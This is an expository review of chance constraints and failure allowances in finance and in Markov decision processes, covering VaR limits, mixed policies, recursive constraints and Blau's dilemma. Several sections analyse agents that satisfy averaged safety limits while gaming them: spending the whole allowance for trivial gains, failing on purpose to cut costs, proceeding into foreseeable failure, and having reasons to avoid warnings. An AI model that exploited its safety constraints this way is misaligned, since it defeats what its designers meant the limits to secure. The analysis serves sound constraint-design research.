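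Frequent checks may not be enough if the investor can plan its trades around them. Basak and Shapiro report that the best plan kept the same structure when they applied their own constraint repeatedly. Repeated limits can also be expensive. For a pension plan with 96% of the assets it needs, Shi and Werker (2012), in *Short-horizon regulation for long-term investors*, estimate that an annual VaR limit can cost about 2.5–3.8% of initial wealth over 15 years. An annual CVaR limit costs about the same and leads to a similar portfolio.

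The result also depends on how prices move. Cuoco and colleagues assume the stock's volatility is constant. *Portfolio choices and VaR constraint with a defaultable asset* (Barucci and Cosso, 2011) studies a stock that becomes more volatile as its price falls and may become worthless. It finds that an investor slightly more cautious than one with logarithmic utility holds more of this stock if they expect a VaR limit to bind later.

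This seems to happen because the limit binds mainly when prices are high, which is when the stock offers the best return for its risk. A cautious investor would normally hold less of the stock because it loses money just as investment opportunities get worse. If the limit will stop the investor from making full use of good times, those times differ less from bad ones, and the investor has less need to hold back. The effect is small, since Barucci and Cosso's method works only for investors very close to logarithmic utility. It also reverses when default is very likely.

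### Price jumps, insurers and linked institutions

In Basak and Shapiro's model, the stock price moves without sudden jumps. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, add crashes and an option that lets the investor trade crash risk separately. They conclude that the risk of jumps makes the constrained investor behave more like one who must stay above the floor with certainty. Halfway to the deadline, the constrained investor is richer than the unconstrained one in more of the bad states when jumps are possible than when they are not.

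Judging by their own figures, this seems to help less at the deadline itself. In one case, the market prices crashes as if they were twice as frequent as they are. At the edge of the worst 1% of states, the constrained investor has about 12 left of an initial 100, while the unconstrained investor has about 17. The gap was also about 5 in the example without jumps, where they had 40 and 45. An investor who ignores crashes when deciding which states to give up will also give up states whose total probability exceeds the failure allowance, and so break the threshold without knowing it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be why many institutions exceeded their VaR limits in the financial crisis.

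A threshold can have the opposite effect on an agent that doesn't bear its own worst losses. Nguyen (2018), in *Non-concave optimal investment with Value-at-Risk constraint*, studies a life insurer that guarantees its policyholders a minimum payment. If its investments are worth less than the guarantee, the policyholders take whatever is left. The owners get nothing, but limited liability protects them from further losses. Without regulation, the insurer therefore plans to have nothing in the worst states, because any money there would go to the policyholders and the owners would rather have it in the states where they share in the profits.

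A VaR limit forces this insurer to cover the guarantee in more states. It still has nothing in the remaining states, but that is no worse than before, because wealth cannot fall below zero. Nguyen finds that the limit makes the insurer invest more prudently and leaves the policyholders better off. If the insurer cared about its total wealth, including the policyholders' share, it would keep something in the worst states. A VaR limit could then lead it to keep less there, as in Basak and Shapiro's model.

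Nguyen also considers a rule that the insurer must always keep its portfolio above a minimum. This prevents outcomes in which nothing is left, but it lowers wealth considerably in good times. If the minimum is fairly low, policyholders can prefer the VaR limit, for example when they supply most of the money and receive only a small share of the profits.

*Risk-taking in financial networks* (Belhaj, Bourlès and Deroïan, 2025) shows that extra protection can also make the tail worse when institutions aim for a fixed probability of default. In its model, banks and other institutions own shares in one another, and each has a small chance of suffering a very large loss on its risky investments. If the others are unharmed, its shares in them help absorb the loss.

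A simplified version shows how the institution uses this cushion. Suppose it has c to absorb losses and puts z into the risky asset, and a shock destroys a random fraction s of that asset. The institution defaults if sz > c, so the probability of default depends only on the ratio c/z. If its shares in other institutions raise c by 20%, it can raise z by 20% without defaulting more often. But when it does default, its creditors lose sz − c, which is also 20% larger for the same s.

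In the full model, closer links lead every institution to take more risk, earn higher expected returns and have a higher CVaR. If the shock also damages the other institutions, this holds on average but not necessarily for each one. The larger losses arise because the institutions use their extra protection to take more risk until they reach the target probability again. They do not come from contagion, because Belhaj and colleagues leave out the possibility that one default causes another.

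### When a threshold makes the tail worse

A threshold has no effect on the worst outcomes if the agent would meet it anyway. The unconstrained investor in the table already stays above 90 in 72% of cases, so a 70% threshold would not change its plan or its worst losses.

The agent must also be able to move resources from its worst outcomes to others. Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility can split its 100 between stock and cash only once, at the start of the year, and cannot borrow. If the stock has a volatility of 25% and an expected return in line with the earlier example, the investor would put everything into the stock without the threshold. To have at least 90 with a probability of 0.99, it can put in no more than about 36. It would then have 67 even if the stock became worthless. Because this investor can fail less often only by taking less risk, the threshold improves all of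 its bad outcomes.

Finally, the agent needs a reason to let the losses fall in the tail. Basak and Shapiro's investor does so because wealth in the worst states is expensive. An agent with limited liability does so because someone else bears the losses, and may neglect the tail even without a threshold. When severe failures are cheap to prevent, a threshold can instead lead the agent to prevent them and allow milder ones. Suppose a heating company can avoid burst pipes by fitting an inexpensive valve, but would need a second boiler to keep every flat warm on the coldest evenings. If both problems count as failures and are equally likely, the company will fit the valve and use the failures the threshold allows to leave some flats cold on those evenings. If the valve cost more than the boiler, it would buy the boiler and leave the pipes at risk.

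## How does an agent acting over many steps spend its failure allowance?

In a complete market, an investor can in effect choose, on the first day, a payoff for every outcome. A robot can't do this because its options tomorrow depend on where it ends up today, and each action on the way may carry some risk of failure. Researchers model such agents with Markov decision processes (MDPs). In an MDP, an agent in state s takes an action a, earns a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action.

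A chance-constrained MDP adds a set of failure states, such as the bottom of a cliff, and limits the probability of entering any of them during the run. Over h steps, the agent has to

maximise E[r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{h−1}, a_{h−1})] subject to P(entering a failure state) ≤ 1 − p.

The failure allowance is the highest probability of failure an agent is allowed. A requirement to reach a goal can also be written as a limit on failure, as Khonji (2023) explains in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs*. Any state other than the goal counts as a failure state if the agent is still there at the last step. An agent that must reach its goal with probability at least 0.95 therefore has a failure allowance of 0.05.

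For a given policy, the probability of failure can be worked out backwards from the last step. If f(s) is the chance of failing in state s itself, the chance of failing there or later is

F(s) = f(s) + (1 − f(s)) × (the average of F over the possible next states).

Small risks add up over many steps. A ten-step mission with a 0.5% risk of failure at each step fails about 4.9% of the time, which is nearly all of a 5% allowance.

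### One allowance for all branches

Without a constraint, the agent can find its best policy by working backwards, picking the best action for each state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on. What it would do in one state doesn't affect the best action in another. A failure allowance changes this because all possible courses of the run share it.

Suppose a robot has one delivery to make, and the weather is equally likely to be good or bad. A shortcut carries a 10% risk of failure in either case, and saves 10 units in good weather and 4 in bad. If its overall failure allowance is 5%, the robot can plan to take the shortcut in only one kind of weather, so it chooses good. If the shortcut saved only 3 units in good weather, the robot would take it in bad weather instead. The best action in bad weather therefore depends on what the robot would have done in good weather.

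This robot runs a 10% risk on a sunny day although its allowance is 5%. It keeps to the allowance because it planned to run no risk in the rain. An agent that follows such a plan has to update its allowance once it sees the weather, here to 10% if it is sunny and to zero if it rains. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that makes this update by deducting the risk it had planned for the branches that did not happen.

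Other models renew the allowance during the run. *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) requires that whenever the agent is safe, it has at least a given probability of staying safe for the next T steps. The paper limits the period because no policy can guarantee a fixed level of safety forever if the disturbances have no upper limit. But an agent that used a 5% allowance in each of 20 successive periods would fail in about 64% of its runs.

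### Keeping track of the budget

Sometimes no single step counts as a failure. A power line can survive a few overloads but not too many, so the total is what matters. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study this version of the problem. Each step has a cost c, and the accumulated cost must stay within a limit d:

P(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d) ≥ p,

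where γ is a number below 1 that gives later costs less weight. Two runs can now reach the same state with different costs behind them, so the state alone no longer determines the chance of failure. Lu and Yi solve this by treating the remaining budget b, the cost that the run can still absorb, as part of the state. For a given policy, the probability q of exceeding the limit then follows step by step:

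q(s, b, t) = the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × q(s′, b − cost of this step, t + 1).

Here a is the action the policy takes in that situation. At the end of a run, q is 1 if the run has exceeded its budget and 0 otherwise. The budget is an amount of cost, whereas the failure allowance is a probability.

For example, suppose that running a line hard overloads it by one unit with probability 0.2 at each step, and that two steps remain.

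| Remaining budget | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.36 |
| Already overspent | 1 |

With a budget of 1, the line has a 0.2 chance of using up the budget at the next step and then a 0.2 chance of exceeding it at the step after, so the chance of exceeding it over the two steps is 0.04. An agent that knows its remaining budget can run the line harder when it has plenty left and more gently when it has little.

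If a single visit to a failure state makes the whole run a failure, the agent only needs to remember whether one has happened. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) adds a variable that starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 when the run becomes unsafe. The agent receives a bonus λ if the variable is still 1 at the end, much like the investor's bonus for reaching its goal.

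The best policy can be hard to find, even though these recursions make it easy to check a policy. Lu and Yi prove that finding the best deterministic policy (one that never chooses at random) is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Khonji notes that constrained MDPs can be NP-hard with only two steps, and gives an efficient approximation for problems where few states share possible futures.

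An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities must also learn them. Lu and Yi's method samples every action in every state, works out which probabilities are consistent with the samples, and assumes the least favourable of these when it calculates the risk of failure. The number of samples it needs is roughly proportional to

(states) × (actions) × [1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1 / ((1 − γ)ρ²)].

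- ε is the loss of reward that the designer will tolerate.
- ρ is a safety margin. The method competes with the best policy whose failure probability is at least ρ below the allowance.

Lu and Yi prove that no method can do much better than this. Halving the safety margin quadruples the second term, so an agent with limited data must leave some of its allowance unused. The result assumes that each action has only a few possible next states and that some planner can handle the NP-hard part. Lu and Yi also give a method that improves a policy by trial and error without estimating the transition probabilities. It is guaranteed only to approach a point where small changes stop helping, and the policy it finds may fail the final safety check.

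Lu and Yi tested the first method on a simulated power network with a battery, where severe accumulated overloads were allowed in at most 15% of runs. With few samples, the method found a policy with a return of 4.452. With 5,000 samples for each action in each state, it found the best policy in all 60 trials, with a return of 4.464. Another agent had a cap on its *average* overload, low enough to guarantee the 15% limit. Even with full knowledge of the network, it reached only 4.455, which they attribute to the cap. Limiting the probability directly therefore allowed a return about 0.2% higher.

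### Why the agent uses the whole allowance

Suppose an agent has two policies. The safe one earns 10 and never fails, while the reckless one earns 100 and always fails. With a 5% failure allowance, the agent can't follow the reckless policy every time, but it can choose at random before each run and follow it 5% of the time. It then earns

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5

on average. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, call this a mixed policy: the agent draws one deterministic policy at the start and follows it throughout. Someone who watched one of the reckless runs would see an agent that made no attempt to avoid failure, although its policy as a whole meets the threshold.

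Every percentage point of failure adds 0.9 to the average reward, so the agent uses all five. It would do the same if the reckless policy earned only 11, for an average of 10.05, or 1,000, for an average of 59.5. If the reckless policy earned 9, the agent would use none of its allowance. More generally, an agent that can randomise will use its whole allowance whenever a riskier policy earns more, because while any allowance remains, it can raise its average reward by shifting a little more probability to that policy.

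The extra reward can also be a lower cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must succeed with probability at least 0.25. It can do nothing, which has no cost and always fails, or make an attempt, which has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. Its lowest-cost policy is to toss a coin and try only on heads. Compared with always trying, this halves the expected cost and lowers the probability of success from 0.5 to exactly 0.25.

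An agent with one such constraint never needs to mix more than two policies. Each policy is a point on a chart of reward against failure probability, and mixing two policies gives the points on the line between them. The best result for any allowance is at one of the original points or on a line between two of them. Schmid and colleagues prove this for continuous states and actions in their 2023 paper.

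As the example of three plans showed, a bonus for success can't always replace the threshold when the agent can't randomise. Ayton and Williams (2018) give another such case in *Vulcan*. Even if the agent can randomise, the bonus alone isn't enough. A bonus of 90 only makes the agent with the 10 and 100 policies indifferent between them, so it must still mix them in the right proportion.

Randomisation isn't always useful. If the agent had a third policy that earned 15 and failed 5% of the time, it would prefer that policy to the mixture. Shen and colleagues prove that randomised policies do strictly better over any range in which the best deterministic reward is a strictly convex function of the allowance, meaning that each extra bit of risk adds more reward than the last. The agent then does better to combine a cautious policy with a much riskier one than to take a moderate risk every time.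 With an allowance of zero, a deterministic policy is enough. Shen and colleagues also show that the agent only needs to choose between two actions in each state, using a biased coin. Adding such a choice to existing learning algorithms improved rewards under the same safety limits on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks.

Designers may still prefer deterministic policies, which are easier to interpret and repeat, as Ayton and Williams point out. But a deterministic agent can often get the same effect as randomizing by linking its choice to an irrelevant event. It could, for example, act recklessly whenever the last two digits of a sensor reading are below 05. Requiring deterministic policies may therefore change very little in an environment with plenty of chance events.

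### What the agent does after it fails

Once a run has failed, nothing the agent does can change that, and it can no longer earn any bonus for success. The constraint therefore stops affecting its choices, which now depend only on reward. An agent that enters a forbidden zone by accident will stay there if staying earns more reward, since further violations carry no penalty. This also makes failing more attractive to an agent that has not yet failed.

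Suppose a mission lasts ten days. A careful day earns 1, a day in a forbidden zone earns 10, and entering the zone counts as failure. If the mission continues after failure, the best reckless policy is to enter on the first day and stay, which earns 100, while a careful mission earns 10. These are the two policies from the earlier example, so an agent with a 5% allowance earns 14.5 on average by choosing the reckless policy 5% of the time.

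Suppose that failure ends the mission once the agent has collected that day's pay. Entering the zone on the first day then earns only 10, the same as a careful mission. The best reckless policy is to work carefully for nine days and enter the zone on the tenth, when there is no later pay to lose, for a total of 19. If the agent does this in 5% of its missions, it earns 10.45 on average. Ending the mission at failure cuts the gain from 4.5 to 0.45, but the agent still uses its whole allowance. If it also forfeited its pay for the day on which it failed, the reckless policy would earn 9 and the agent would never choose it.

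Published models differ in how they count rewards and costs when an agent fails. Brázdil and colleagues turn failure states into dead ends where the agent earns nothing more, though it keeps the reward for the action that led there. Ayton and Williams also end the mission at failure, an assumption they say isn't strictly necessary but avoids a "nuanced discussion" of how an agent should act after failing. In one of their tests, the failing action itself earns nothing. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, considers two objectives for an agent with a goal to reach. One averages the cost of successful runs only, and the other also counts the cost of a failed run up to the point where the goal is out of reach.

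| Model | What happens at failure | What counts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Brázdil and colleagues | The run ends | Nothing |
| Ayton and Williams | The run ends | Nothing |
| Schmid and colleagues, 2026 | The agent stays in a failure state | Nothing, under their new objective |
| Otsubo | The goal is out of reach | Nothing |
| Khonji | The run continues | All rewards |
| Lu and Yi | The run continues | All rewards |
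| Schmid and colleagues, 2023 | The run continues | All costs |
| Shen and colleagues | The run continues | All rewards, and the constraint applies again if the agent returns to safety |

The rule in the last row could even give an agent a reason to stay outside the safe region if it earns more there, because returning would make the constraint apply again.

Leaving failed runs out of the objective works well when the agent earns rewards. The reckless policy would then be worth 0 instead of 100, and the agent would have no use for its allowance. When the agent minimises costs, the same rule can backfire, because a failed run adds no cost. Schmid and colleagues introduced their objective because standard policies sometimes fail on purpose to save costs, and they point out that leaving out failed runs could lead an agent to make its highest-cost runs fail. They avoid this by also leaving out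 very high-cost successes and not counting them towards the threshold, so the agent gains nothing by turning them into failures.

But none of these rules gives the agent a reason to limit the damage after it fails. An agent whose later costs and rewards don't count is indifferent between stopping and carrying on. It is realistic to assume that failure ends the run if a fall would destroy the robot. If the robot could survive, its designers would have to switch it off for the assumption to hold.

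### Linking the allowance to the reward

A fixed allowance also lets the agent take substantial risks for trivial gains. The agent above accepted a 5% chance of failure to raise its average reward from 10 to 10.05. Ayton and Williams describe the same problem for an underwater vehicle exploring the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa. With a small allowance, the vehicle keeps away from obstacles even if the most interesting samples lie beside them, but with a large one it goes close to obstacles for samples that are only slightly better.

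Their answer is a risk-bounding function Δ, which sets the allowance according to the reward that the whole policy can expect:

P(failure) ≤ Δ(expected reward).

The function must be concave and never fall, so a higher reward can justify more risk, but each extra unit of reward raises the justified risk by no more than the unit before it.

How well this works depends on the function. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent would be reckless if its safe policy earns 10 and it can randomise. The first function, 0.004 × reward, comes from a small example by Ayton and Williams. The second is 0.05 × (1 − e⁻ˣ), where x is the expected reward *above* the safe policy's 10.

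| Reward of the reckless policy | Fixed 5% allowance | 0.004 × reward | 0.05 × (1 − e⁻ˣ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5% | 4% | 0 |
| 100 | 5% | 6.25% | 4.9% |
| 250 | 5% | 100% | 5% |

The first function does little to prevent the agent from taking risks for trivial gains. The safe policy's reward of 10 already justifies a 4% chance of failure, and the agent uses that allowance even when recklessness earns only 11. The function also lets the agent increase its allowance by failing. When recklessness earns 250, the expected reward is high enough to justify failing every time. The second function avoids both problems because it counts only the gain over the safe policy and caps the allowance at 5%. However, the designer has to know roughly what a safe policy can earn.

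A risk-bounding function ties the branches of a plan together even more closely, since extra reward in one branch can justify extra risk in another. Ayton and Williams's algorithm, called Vulcan, gets around this by checking each possible successful run separately. If S is the probability of surviving all the risks along a run, Vulcan requires

(1 − S) / S ≤ Δ(the reward expected from the actions in that run).

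If every successful run passes, the whole policy satisfies the constraint, but the check is stricter than it needs to be. With a fixed 5% allowance, it would stop the delivery robot from taking its shortcut in good weather, because S is 0.9 and the left side is about 11%, which is above the allowance. The robot could no longer save its allowance when it rains and use it all in good weather. This prevents large risks in particular branches but reduces the reward somewhat.

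The loss in reward was small in a test with three gambling machines, each with a 0.05% to 0.15% chance of ending the game every time the agent played it. The risk-bounding function was 0.002 × reward. In games of two to eight plays, the policies Vulcan converges to earned at most 3.3% less than the best deterministic policy. For a game of ten plays with a fixed allowance of 1.25%, Vulcan took 310 seconds to reliably produce complete policies, which earned 1.2% less than the best policy on average. An earlier search method took 3,516 seconds to find the best policy.

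Ayton and Williams then simulated a vehicle that collected samples as it moved. It had nine moves and about 35 trillion possible histories, and Vulcan planned its policy in three minutes. The vehicle could take a risky route through a narrow gap between two obstacles. In the runs they describe, it went through the gap if it had already collected good samples or expected to find more nearby, and turned away after poor readings. The tests with the gambling machines measured speed and lost reward, so the evidence that the function leads to better use of risk comes mainly from these runs.

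## Why might an agent choose to fail when it could still comply?

The delivery robot's limit applied only once, before it saw the weather, so by planning to take no risk in the rain, it could take a larger risk on a sunny day. Many models apply the limit this way. Lu and Yi, for example, calculate the probability of failure only from the agent's starting position. The same calculation can lead an agent to continue towards a failure it can foresee and could still avoid.

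### The rover and the rocks

In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) describe a rover choosing between two tunnels in a cave. Crossing rocks damages its wheels at a cost of 10, and its expected total cost must be at most 5. Tunnel A offers the higher reward but is equally likely to be rocky or clear. Tunnel B is known to be clear. Before choosing, the rover gets a reading from a sensor that is right 80% of the time.

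If the sensor detects rocks in tunnel A, the probability of rocks there rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of entering rises to 8. If it detects none, the probability falls to 0.2 and the expected cost to 2. The two readings are equally likely, so before the reading the expected cost is

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5,

which is exactly the limit. In the simplified version that Ho and colleagues solve, tunnel A earns 12 whatever the reading, more than any other plan, so the optimal policy always takes it. In half of all runs, the rover has seen a warning, expects a cost of 8 and drives in anyway, although another action would keep it within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

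Their limit is on expected cost, but it becomes a limit on the probability of failure if failure costs 1 and everything else costs 0. Suppose crossing rocks counts as failure and the rover must succeed with probability at least 0.5. The same policy fails with probability 0.8 after a warning and 0.2 otherwise. This averages 0.5, so the policy meets the threshold.

A stricter threshold doesn't stop an agent from choosing to fail after a rare warning, because a rare branch adds little to the average. If the threshold is p, a warning comes with probability w, and the agent runs no risk without one, its failure probability after a warning can be as high as (1 − p)/w. With a 95% threshold and a warning in one run out of 10, that is 50%. If the warning comes in at most one run out of 20, the agent can plan to fail every time it sees one and still meet the threshold. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained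 Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) likewise criticizes averaged limits because an improbable observation can leave the agent in an extremely unsafe position.

The limit does not give the rover a reason to drive over rocks. When Ho and colleagues raised it to 1,000, far too high to matter, the best policy still earned 12 at an expected cost of 5. The rover prefers tunnel A anyway, and a limit of 5 fails to stop it. This holds more generally if the agent can randomise. A binding limit then acts like a price on failure, and raising that price never leads an agent to choose a higher probability of failure in the same situation. (It may still make failures more severe, as it did for Basak and Shapiro's investor.)

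### Haviv's example

Finding the best policy by working backwards relies on Richard Bellman's principle of optimality. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) quotes him as saying that after the first decision, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the resulting state. For example, if the best route from home to the airport passes the station, the rest of that route must also be the best route from the station to the airport.

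Moshe Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that a constrained problem can have a single optimal policy that violates this principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, go through his example. An agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. Chance first sends it to one of two places, with equal probability. In one of them it has no choices to make, earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. In the other, called y, it has two options:

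- Action a earns $10 per step and keeps the time in bad states to 5% or less.
- Action b earns $20 per step, with 10% of the time in bad states.

An agent that started at y would choose b, since 10% is within the limit. But an agent that reaches y from the beginning has to choose a, because b would bring its average to 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%. It gives up $10 per step because of the risk in the other branch, which it has already avoided. In the rover example, good luck in one branch allowed the agent to take more risk in the unlucky one, whereas here the unlucky branch uses up most of the allowance and leaves less for the lucky one.

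Chong and colleagues reply that a form of Bellman's principle survives if the agent updates its limit along the way. At y, the limit becomes whatever the other branch has left over:

(0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.05.

With a 5% limit, action a is the best choice at y, as the original policy prescribes. The same provably holds at every state the policy can reach, provided that a suitable Lagrange multiplier for the constraint exists. This multiplier is the same in every state, so the agent trades reward against time in bad states at a constant rate, even though its limit changes.

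They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, and they give their own example against it. Someone wants to be broke at most 30% of the time and has a one in 1,000 chance of winning the lottery. Without a win, this person is broke 20% of the time. The updated limit after a win is (0.3 − 0.999 × 0.2)/0.001, or about 10,000%. A limit above 100% rules nothing out, and the best plan is to squander the winnings.

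Haviv preferred a sample-path constraint, which the agent must satisfy with probability one, meaning in essentially every run. Ross and Varadarajan had compared such constraints with limits on the average in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989). Under such a constraint, a lottery winner could no longer squander the money. But no policy would be allowed in Haviv's example, because half of all runs end up in the place with 20% bad time, whatever the agent does. The idea is even less useful for a success threshold, because a single run either fails or succeeds, so a limit on every run would forbid failure altogether.

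Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect. In Haviv's example, the limit would apply to the time spent in bad states after action a and after action b, but not to the other branch. The agent can then choose b at y, wherever it started.

### Applying the limit again after every observation

Ho and colleagues propose recursive constraints, which require the agent's total expected cost to stay within the original limit at every point in the run. The total combines the expected cost of what the agent has done so far and what it still plans to do, given everything it has observed. After a warning, the rover has incurred no cost, but entering tunnel A would add 8 and exceed the limit, so it may not enter.

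They prove three things about this rule. First, if any policy satisfies it, at least one of the best policies is deterministic. Randomising cannot help because every policy in a mixture has to comply on its own. An agent allowed to fail 5% of the time could no longer choose a reckless policy for 5% of its runs, because once it had chosen that policy it would be certain to fail. Second, Bellman's principle holds again if the remaining limit is treated as part of the state. Third, working backwards repeatedly converges to the best achievable reward, as long as the first estimate correctly identifies the situations from which the agent can still comply.

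In the simplified example, the rover can also take a detour that earns 10 at a cost of 5 and avoids the decision at the tunnels. This detour is its best plan under recursive constraints. A rover that plans with the ordinary limit and then replans after its reading does much worse. It drives up to the tunnels on a plan that should earn 12, but half of the time it sees rocks and changes its plan. In simulations it averaged 6.12, about what it would get by earning 12 in half of its runs and nothing in the others.

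Ho and colleagues compared their recursive planner with several planners that apply the limit only at the start. The table shows results for one of these, CGCP, and for the recursive planner, which never broke the recursive limit. In the tiger task, an agent pays to listen before it opens one of two doors. In the rock-sampling tasks, a rover decides which rocks are worth collecting.

| Task | Cost limit | Runs over the limit, CGCP | Reward, CGCP | Reward, recursive | Average cost, CGCP | Average cost, recursive |
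|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified rover | 5 | 51% | 12.00 | 10.00 | 5.19 | 5.00 |
| Tiger | 3 | 75% | −1.69 | −5.75 | 3.00 | 2.98 |
| Rock sampling, small | 1 | 51% | 10.43 | 6.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Rock sampling, medium | 1 | 41% | 11.98 | 11.77 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Rock sampling, large | 1 | 36% | 10.78 | 6.61 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Three tunnels | 1 | 50% | 1.61 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.44 |

In the three-tunnel task, the CGCP rover took the most rewarding tunnel 51% of the time even when it had observed rocks there, while the recursive planner never did. A version of CGCP that replanned at every step earned less than the original in five of the six tasks and still broke the limit in five.

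The high violation rates should count less against CGCP because it never had to satisfy the recursive limit. The average costs seem more informative. They fell by more than half in the three-tunnel task but hardly changed in the other five. In those five, the recursive rule mostly changed which runs incurred the cost, and the agent earned less reward as a result. A slower search may also explain part of the lost reward. With a limit of 1,000 on the medium rock-sampling task, the recursive planner reached a reward of only 15.3 after 1,000 seconds, while an ordinary unconstrained planner reached 24.0.

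The rule can also exclude good plans because some of their branches leave the agent no way to comply. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) gives an example, slightly simplified here, in which an agent must succeed with probability at least 0.5 and has two options. The safe option always succeeds but earns nothing. The risky option leads with equal probability to a state where the agent is certain to succeed and earns 1, or to a state where it is certain to fail and earns nothing. If the threshold applies only at the start, the agent takes the risky option and earns 0.5 on average. If every later state must also meet the threshold, the agent has to take the safe option and earns nothing.

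A recursive limit makes the failure allowance depend on what the agent can observe. Suppose an engine has a 4% chance of failing on a trip, and the agent is allowed a 5% chance of failure. Without a warning light, the agent can start the engine. Now suppose a light comes on a minute before each failure, too late to do anything about it. Once the light is on, the probability of failure is 100%, so a plan that includes the trip breaks the limit, even though the light doesn't make the engine more dangerous.

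### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers had noticed a similar problem decades earlier. In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974), R. A. Blau gave an example in which information has negative value for an agent with a chance constraint, and perfect information is worse than partial information.

An agent is allowed to fail with probability up to 5% and faces a hazard that occurs with probability 4%. The hazard causes failure unless the agent has bought protection, which costs 1. Without further information, the agent can skip the protection because the 4% risk is within its allowance. Now suppose it learns in advance whether the hazard will occur, and must stay within the 5% limit given what it then knows. When the hazard is coming, failure is certain without protection, so the agent has to buy it. The information therefore raises its average spending from 0 to 0.04.

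The next table adds two imperfect detectors. The last column is for a different agent, which has no threshold but loses 20 whenever it fails.

| What the agent learns | How often it buys protection | P(failure) | Average spending | Spending plus 20 per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never | 4% | 0 | 0.80 |
| Half of all hazards, no false alarms | 2% | 2% | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| All hazards, no false alarms | 4% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
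| All hazards, plus false alarms in 6% of cases | 10% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first three rows reproduce Blau's ordering. The detector with false alarms is the most expensive because each alarm means a 40% risk and the agent must buy protection every time.

Information looks harmful to this agent because its objective counts spending but not the failures it prevents. The agent would pay up to 0.04 to avoid a perfect detector. Recursive constraints can also give an agent a reason to avoid receiving warnings, although they stop it from ignoring the ones it receives. Under these constraints, the rover without a sensor could take tunnel A, earn 12 and comply at an expected cost of 5. With the sensor, it takes the detour and earns 10, also at a cost of 5.

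This doesn't happen when the threshold already binds without information. If the hazard had a 6% probability, the uninformed agent would have to buy protection every time, at a cost of 1. Perfect information would cut its average spending to 0.06.

Charnes and Cooper, who had developed chance-constrained programming, answered Blau in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They complained that he drew broad philosophical conclusions about statistics from the example but only sketched the arguments for them. Jagannathan worked out the value of sample information for chance-constrained models in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985). He introduced a utility function, and the value of information then behaved normally. LaValle objected in his *Response to “Use of Sample Information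 in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) that adding the utility function produces a problem that is not equivalent to the original, and so does not refute Blau. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987), Nau used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

The agent that loses 20 per failure buys protection whenever the risk is above 5%, so it makes the same choices as the agent with the threshold in every row of the table. But it values perfect information at 0.76, while the agent with the threshold values it at −0.04. A utility function can therefore match an agent's choices in every situation it faces and still imply the opposite about whether the agent should look for warnings.

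Sulganik and Zilcha (1996), in *The Value of Information*, give a more general explanation. David Blackwell proved in 1953 that an agent that maximises expected utility never does worse with more information, since it can ignore what it learns. His theorem assumes that the same actions remain available whatever the agent learns. That assumption can also fail without a chance constraint. For example, a manager who receives news about the firm's prospects may lose the right to trade its shares. Sulganik and Zilcha prove that more information is still always beneficial if every action available after a vague signal remains available after each of the more precise signals that could lie behind it. In Blau's case, the agent is allowed to skip protection when it knows nothing but not after a warning, so the condition fails. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds the same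 pattern for agents that don't know the exact probabilities and plan for the worst case. Free information can hurt them only if they can't ignore it.

### Is the original policy a defect or a commitment?

Haviv and Ho's group both regard the original policy as defective, and Ho's group calls the behaviour clearly unsuitable where safety is critical. Their objection fits a principle that Chong and colleagues quote from Alexander Shapiro: decisions should not depend on scenarios that the agent already knows cannot happen. Once the rover has seen rocks, the low cost it would have had after a clear reading should not affect its decision.

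The other view is that the agent made a reasonable plan and is carrying it out. The designers accepted an average cost of 5, and the rover meets that average. A rover without a sensor would drive into the same tunnel and damage its wheels just as often, but it would break no rule. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) says a consistent policy leads to a "commitment to previous decisions", and treats contracts that bind the agent in advance as limits on its later options.

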